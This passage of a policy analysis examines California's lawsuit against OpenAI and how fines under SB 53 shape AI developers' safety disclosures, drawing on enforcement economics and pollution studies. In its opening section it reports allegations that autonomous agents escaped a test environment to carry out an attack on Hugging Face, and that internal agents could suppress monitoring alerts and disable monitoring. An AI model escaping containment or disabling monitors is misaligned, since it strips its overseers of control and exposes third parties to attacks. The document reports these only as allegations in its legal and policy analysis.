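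SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets California sue over business practices that violate other statutes. But Bonta can win on either ground without proving a violation of SB 53, so he does not have to show that anyone faced a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, or that OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident.

The state mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but removed protections from the models during testing. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days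 later.

The complaint also alleges other incidents. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That comes closer than the hack to SB 53's fourth kind of incident, though the state would again have to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

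Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, including some of the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said it could not tell how widespread the problem was because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. The office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

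SB 53 has no penalty for refusing to answer the attorney general's questions, so it would be little help with this part of the dispute even if the allegation were true. When a company responds inadequately to a subpoena, the usual remedy is to ask a judge to order it to comply, and to hold it in contempt if it still refuses. In the European Union, the Commission could fine a developer for refusing, without proving that the missing documents contained anything incriminating.

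OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

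The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations of this law in other ways, such as by the number of misleading communications. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising. The penalty was $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

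The other remedies may matter more to OpenAI. The state wants injunctions that would force the company to change its practices, and it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a sum of money, so it would not have entitled Bonta to an order requiring better monitoring even if he had proved a violation.

Independent reviews could help either side. OpenAI's public statements about the attack are generally admissible against it, so the state may not need an outsider to prove the basic facts. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research could help explain what the agents did, but the investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, which is central to the suit. For that, the state will need other experts with access to records of the test environment's design, the alerts staff received and the decisions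 they made. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand those records in pre-trial discovery, and the judge can punish OpenAI for withholding them.

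## How fines change what developers do and disclose

Few deficient filings are likely to lead to a lawsuit, so a developer tempted to submit one can weigh the fine against the chance of having to pay it. Fines can also have effects legislators don't want, because a developer can lower its risk of being fined by promising, publishing or writing down less.

### The expected fine

In *Crime and Punishment*, an economics essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money another way. The state can discourage them by raising either the chance of conviction or the punishment. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the punishment. Catching a few offenders and fining them heavily may seem cheapest, though, because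 catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing.

For a deficient safety filing, the chance of paying has three parts:

expected fine = chance of review × sensitivity × chance that the authority penalises a flagged deficiency × fine

Suppose, for illustration, that the authority reviews a quarter of all filings, its reviewers recognise half of the deficient filings they review, and half of those they flag lead to a fine. The chance that a deficient filing leads to a fine is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or one in 16.

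| Fine | Amount if the developer has to pay | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for one violation | $1 million | $62,500 |
| $1 million a day for 180 days | $180 million | $11.25 million |
| 3% of a $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | $75 million |

Suppose a misleading report is worth $50 million to the developer because it avoids delaying a release. That is less than half a day's revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. Only the last fine in the table would outweigh the gain. The fine would have to be $800 million ($50 million ÷ 0.0625) to offset it exactly.

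Better enforcement would reduce the fine needed. If the authority reviewed every filing, recognised 90 per cent of the deficient ones and penalised 80 per cent of those, a fine of about $69 million would be enough. But a single $1 million fine would be too small however much the authority reviewed, because a developer certain to pay it would still come out $49 million ahead.

The formula leaves out everything a developer could lose besides the fine. Customers might cancel contracts, victims might sue, and a court might order the company to change its practices. The largest loss could come from investors. Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. If news of a false filing reduced that value by 0.1 per cent, the loss would exceed the $800 million fine. However, these losses also depend on someone discovering and publicising the problem, and investors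 may ignore an omission that looks technical.

### What fines did to paper mills

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53, so there is no comparable evidence on AI developers yet. Water pollution is a useful analogy because American factories also report their own pollution.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 jurisdictions between 1988 and 1996. The mills reported their discharges of two common pollutants to regulators every month. They exceeded their limits 423 times, and regulators imposed 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000.

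The researchers estimated each mill's chance of exceeding its limit in a given month, allowing for its size, past emissions, inspections and local conditions. They then compared the estimates with and without each fine. A fine reduced the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and the other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. In the second year the reduction shrank to about 27 per cent.

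Formal notices and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection had much less effect than an additional fine. The size of a fine seemed to matter less than whether one was imposed, since a fine 10 per cent larger reduced violations by only about 1 per cent more.

The fines averaged about $2,700 per violation across all 423 violations, so the formula alone would not predict such a strong response. Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that mills did not know how willing their regulator was to punish them, and learned from what happened to their neighbours.

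The same could happen with AI. Suppose developers believe that the authority will penalise one flagged deficiency in 20, but after its first successful case they believe it will penalise half. The expected fine then rises tenfold with no change in the law. All the frontier developers would probably hear about that case immediately, but if the effect faded as it did among the mills, the authority would soon need another successful case.

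The main weakness of the study is that the mills measured their own pollution. If managers had responded to a fine by falsifying their reports, the figures would have looked just as good. To check for this, Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector present and found no significant difference in what the mills reported. This is evidence against falsification, but it is not conclusive, because inspectors discussed their plans with managers beforehand and only about 40 per cent of inspections included any sampling.

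Mill employees could go to prison for intentional misreporting, whereas the offences in SB 53 carry no penalty for individuals. AI test results are also harder to check than water samples. If developers reported fewer problems after a fine, the authority would need independent evidence to tell whether they had become safer or were just disclosing less.

Other studies of pollution also suggest that penalties work, though not equally well for every company. Shimshack and Ward describe earlier research by Stafford, who found fewer hazardous-waste violations after the maximum penalty rose. Her study had no data on the penalties regulators imposed, so the threat alone may have had some effect. *When and Why do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) examined air pollution at 116 paper mills from 1979 to 1990 and found that enforcement increased compliance. Mills owned by larger firms responded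 less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If large AI companies behave similarly, reviews may achieve little without penalties.

### Why owning up should cost less

Suppose a developer discovers that it skipped a test required by its own framework. If it says nothing, its expected fine under the assumptions above is $62,500. If it tells the attorney general, who then wins the maximum penalty, it pays $1 million, 16 times as much. SB 53 doesn't guarantee a lower fine for a developer that reports itself.

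Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how to fix this without encouraging more violations. Call the fine for a concealed violation s, the chance of having to pay it p, and the fine for a self-reported violation r. A developer that cares only about money will report itself if:

r ≤ p × s

Suppose a developer that hides a violation has a probability p of being caught and fined s, while one that confesses is fined r. If the authority sets r equal to p × s, the developer pays the same on average either way, so the option to confess gives it no more reason to commit the violation. A slightly lower r would give it a reason to confess. The authority also saves money because it does not have to search for violations that developers have already reported.

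If a developer that conceals a violation has a one-in-16 chance of paying an $800 million fine, the fine for a self-reported violation should be at most $50 million. A $50 million fine deters developers just as much as the larger one, because the expected fine for concealment is also $50 million.

Confessing can have costs beyond the fine. Suppose the developer would lose $20 million in business as soon as the violation became known, whoever revealed it. Silence now costs an average of 0.0625 × $820 million, or $51.25 million, so the developer will confess only if the fine for doing so is no more than $31.25 million. If the maximum fine is $1 million, silence costs an average of only $1.3 million, and the developer would keep quiet even if the authority waived the whole fine. Leniency therefore works only if the average cost of silence is higher than the cost of the business lost by confessing.

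Confidential reporting can reduce the business that developers lose by disclosing safety information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also proposes rewarding developers that share safety information by giving only them access to what others share. Some of its co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, a likely participant in such an exchange.

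The discount for self-reporting should not apply once the authority has started asking about the violation, because by then the developer is much less likely to escape a fine. The discount also shouldn't normally reduce the fine to nothing. If self-reporting always cancelled the fine, a developer could save money by skipping an expensive test, releasing its model and reporting itself the next day.

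In other fields, the law already punishes concealment separately from the conduct being concealed. Kaplow and Shavell cite an American law under which a company's failure to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to fines or imprisonment, on top of any penalty for the release. Federal sentencing guidelines are also harsher on organisations that don't report their own crimes.

### Vaguer frameworks

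A developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise "appropriate testing" rather than three named tests. ARI points out that SB 53 doesn't stop a company from promising to do essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, or from dropping a promise by publishing an updated framework.

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026 may seem to be an example. Earlier versions required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capability levels and implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not put them in place. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version dropped the commitment to pause. The new version also made a demanding security standard, meant to stop hackers backed by foreign governments from stealing model weights, a recommendation for the whole industry. A new roadmap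 sets safety goals that the company describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

When Anthropic weakened the RSP, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, the RSP was no longer the document it used to comply with the law. Anthropic had outlined a separate compliance plan on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It called this plan its Frontier Compliance Framework and said that the RSP would remain its voluntary policy. Weakening the RSP would therefore have done little to protect the company from fines for breaking its legal framework, although the timing might suggest that aim. The change could have reduced the risk of a claim that the RSP itself was misleading, since SB 53's ban on false statements also covers voluntary documents, but there is no evidence that this was the motive.

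Anthropic did not mention fines in its own explanation. The company wrote that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Even a long laboratory trial did not settle whether the risk was high. Anthropic also cited slow government action and safeguards that one company might be unable to achieve alone. When it endorsed SB 53, it had listed financial penalties for breaking framework commitments among the law's provisions.

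Williams and Freund think acting alone is difficult, but they also describe another problem with Anthropic's old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. That incentive existed without any fine, and a legal penalty for failing to apply the safeguards could have strengthened it.

The revision also strengthened some commitments. Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and kept its existing safeguards. Its binding compliance framework is in some respects broader than the voluntary RSP. The new RSP dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, according to Williams and Freund, but the compliance framework covers all three, possibly because of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

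One company's revision isn't enough to show whether fines make frameworks vaguer. Researchers could count the specific, checkable commitments in several companies' frameworks before and after January 2026 and compare the counts with those for companies the law does not cover.

Legislators can respond by setting minimum requirements, so that a developer cannot avoid a fine by promising nothing. According to ARI, the version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 required reasonable safety protocols and prohibited releases that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended act relies mainly on disclosure, as California's law does. Companies could still set more ambitious goals in a separate document, as Anthropic does, without risking a fine for missing them.

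Reviewers also need to see what each revision removed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. The company publishes marked-up copies of several updates, but its list of versions shows none for the February revision, which changed the most. A law could require a marked-up copy of every revised framework.

### Heavier redaction

Fines for false statements may lead developers to redact more, since a developer can't be fined for a misleading figure it never publishes. SB 53 makes this easier by allowing redactions for reasons as broad as protecting trade secrets and public safety.

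It is unclear whether this has happened. METR found Anthropic's redactions largely justified in the reports it reviewed, but a company that invites outsiders to check its redactions may not be typical. Anthropic's new policy provides for independent review of heavily redacted risk reports only when a model is "highly capable", a threshold Williams and Freund call very high.

Redacting a report would be a much less useful way to avoid fines if a reviewer had the full text. Kolt and colleagues propose giving different readers different amounts of information. Governments would see how developers build and use their models, while information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and participating developers. These two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a safety technique may also be a commercial secret. Governments would also have to protect what they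 received, or developers would have a good reason to withhold information.

The authority could let developers redact the public version of a report but fine them for removing anything from the reviewer's copy. Redacting a false figure from the public version would then not change the chance of a fine for it.

### Fewer written records

A developer that expects reviewers to read its test logs, emails and minutes may tell staff to discuss doubts by phone, or may run informal tests without logging them. Honest companies might do this too if cautious lawyers advise it.

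Missing records reduce a reviewer's sensitivity. If they lower it from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected cost of a $1.2 billion fine falls from $75 million to $30 million. Keeping poor records would then save the developer $45 million on average.

No study appears to have measured whether frontier developers have started writing less down. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time, but this is an opinion article and does not test how companies behave. At least one developer, Anthropic, shows signs of moving the other way. Its roadmap includes a goal of keeping centralised records of all its critical AI development activities and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. The goal is not binding, and the company's lawyers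 may be concerned that prosecutors could also use these records.

Legislators can list the records that developers must keep and make it a separate offence for any to be missing. A missing record is easier to prove than a misleading claim. If the authority still reviews a quarter of filings, but reviewers notice 90 per cent of missing records and 80 per cent of those lead to a penalty, the chance of a fine is 18 per cent. The fine would then have to be $250 million to offset the $45 million saving. If it were much smaller, a developer could still save money by losing the records.

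### Floods of trivial incident reports

If a developer can be fined for failing to report an incident but not for reporting too many, it may report anything that might conceivably count as one. Banks that face fines for missing suspicious transactions have long been accused of doing this.

California's law is unlikely to produce a flood of reports because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly, but a broader definition might. If six developers each reported 80 incidents, about the number of losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to California, the authority would have 480 reports. If five of those were serious and the authority had time to investigate only 20, chosen at random, it would have a 19 per cent chance of examining at least one of the serious ones.

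Discouraging minor reports would be a mistake, because near misses can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Kolt and colleagues note that existing incident databases largely leave them out. Developers could report serious incidents immediately and list near misses in a short monthly log, which the authority could sample at random. To stop developers from hiding serious incidents in the log, the authority could fine them for knowingly misclassifying incidents.

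### Are the fines too small or too large?

One objection to small fixed fines is that large companies will treat them as a cost of doing business. The expected-fine calculation supports this. A company with a turnover of $40 billion would hardly notice an expected fine of $62,500, and it takes in more than the full $1 million fine every 15 minutes.

The opposite objection is that large fines for honest mistakes make companies less candid. An honest developer can also be fined by mistake. Suppose reviewers check a quarter of filings and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the sound ones, and the authority wrongly penalises a tenth of those flagged. The chance that a sound filing leads to a fine is then 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 400. If the fine is $1.2 billion, the expected cost is $3 million per sound filing. The developer may spend part of that amount on lawyers who remove anything a reviewer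 might misunderstand.

Both objections are reasonable, and they concern different behaviour. A fine that is too small for deliberate concealment may still be too large for a careless omission. Four common penalty designs differ in how far they separate concealment from carelessness.

| Design | Does it stop large companies from treating fines as a cost of business? | Does it protect honest developers? |
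|---|---|---|
| Graduated fines | Yes, if the highest fines rise with turnover | Yes, if honest mistakes bring only low fines |
| Cure period | No, if deliberate violators can use it too | Yes |
| Daily fines | Yes, for refusals and overdue documents | Only if the count starts when the developer learns of the problem |
| Safe harbour for self-reporting | Yes, if concealment remains expensive | Yes, if the developer reports promptly |

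**Graduated fines** depend on how serious or deliberate a violation was. A law might set the fine at 0.01 per cent of turnover for a careless omission and 3 per cent for a deliberate lie, which would be $4 million and $1.2 billion for the company above. The lower rate would cut the expected fine for an honest filing from $3 million to $10,000, provided the authority mistook sound filings only for careless ones and not for lies.

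It is hard to prove that a lie was deliberate. If this difficulty reduced the chance of a penalty after a correct flag from 50 to 20 per cent, the expected fine for lying would fall from $75 million to $30 million, which would no longer offset a $50 million gain. Reviewing half of all filings instead of a quarter would raise the expected fine to $60 million.

New York and Illinois instead raise the maximum fine for later violations. This makes sense for a company that ignores a warning, but it adds little deterrence when few violations are detected. If each deficient filing has a one-in-16 chance of a penalty and the outcomes are independent, a company that submits two has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of being penalised for both.

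A **cure period** gives a developer time to correct a filing before it owes a fine. This makes sense for omissions anyone can see, such as a missing test result, because the public gets the information sooner and without a court case. It does not work for hidden falsehoods, because a developer can wait to correct one until a reviewer notices, as it can under South Korea's law. Legislators could limit cure periods to visible omissions and allow each developer only one per kind of mistake.

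Daily fines work best when a developer knows what it has to do and is refusing to do it. If it won't hand over its test logs, the fine grows each day until it complies. For false statements, the total depends heavily on when the fine starts. At $1 million a day from publication, an honest mistake that nobody noticed for 180 days would cost $180 million. If the fine started when the authority notified the developer, a mistake corrected in five days would cost $5 million. But a developer that had lied could pay the same $5 million by correcting its statement just as quickly, so deliberate lies need a separate and much larger fine.

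A **safe harbour** guarantees a reduced fine, or none, to anyone who meets certain conditions. For example, the American aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA, unless it involved an accident or a crime. An AI regulator could offer something similar to developers that report a violation before anyone asks, hand over the relevant records and fix the cause.

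Developers that break the rules deliberately should pay enough to cancel what they gained, even if they confess. For honest mistakes, the authority could waive the fine if the developer had taken reasonable care, since there was no gain to cancel. A developer would confess only if it trusted the offer of leniency, so the law or a published policy should set the conditions, rather than each attorney general.
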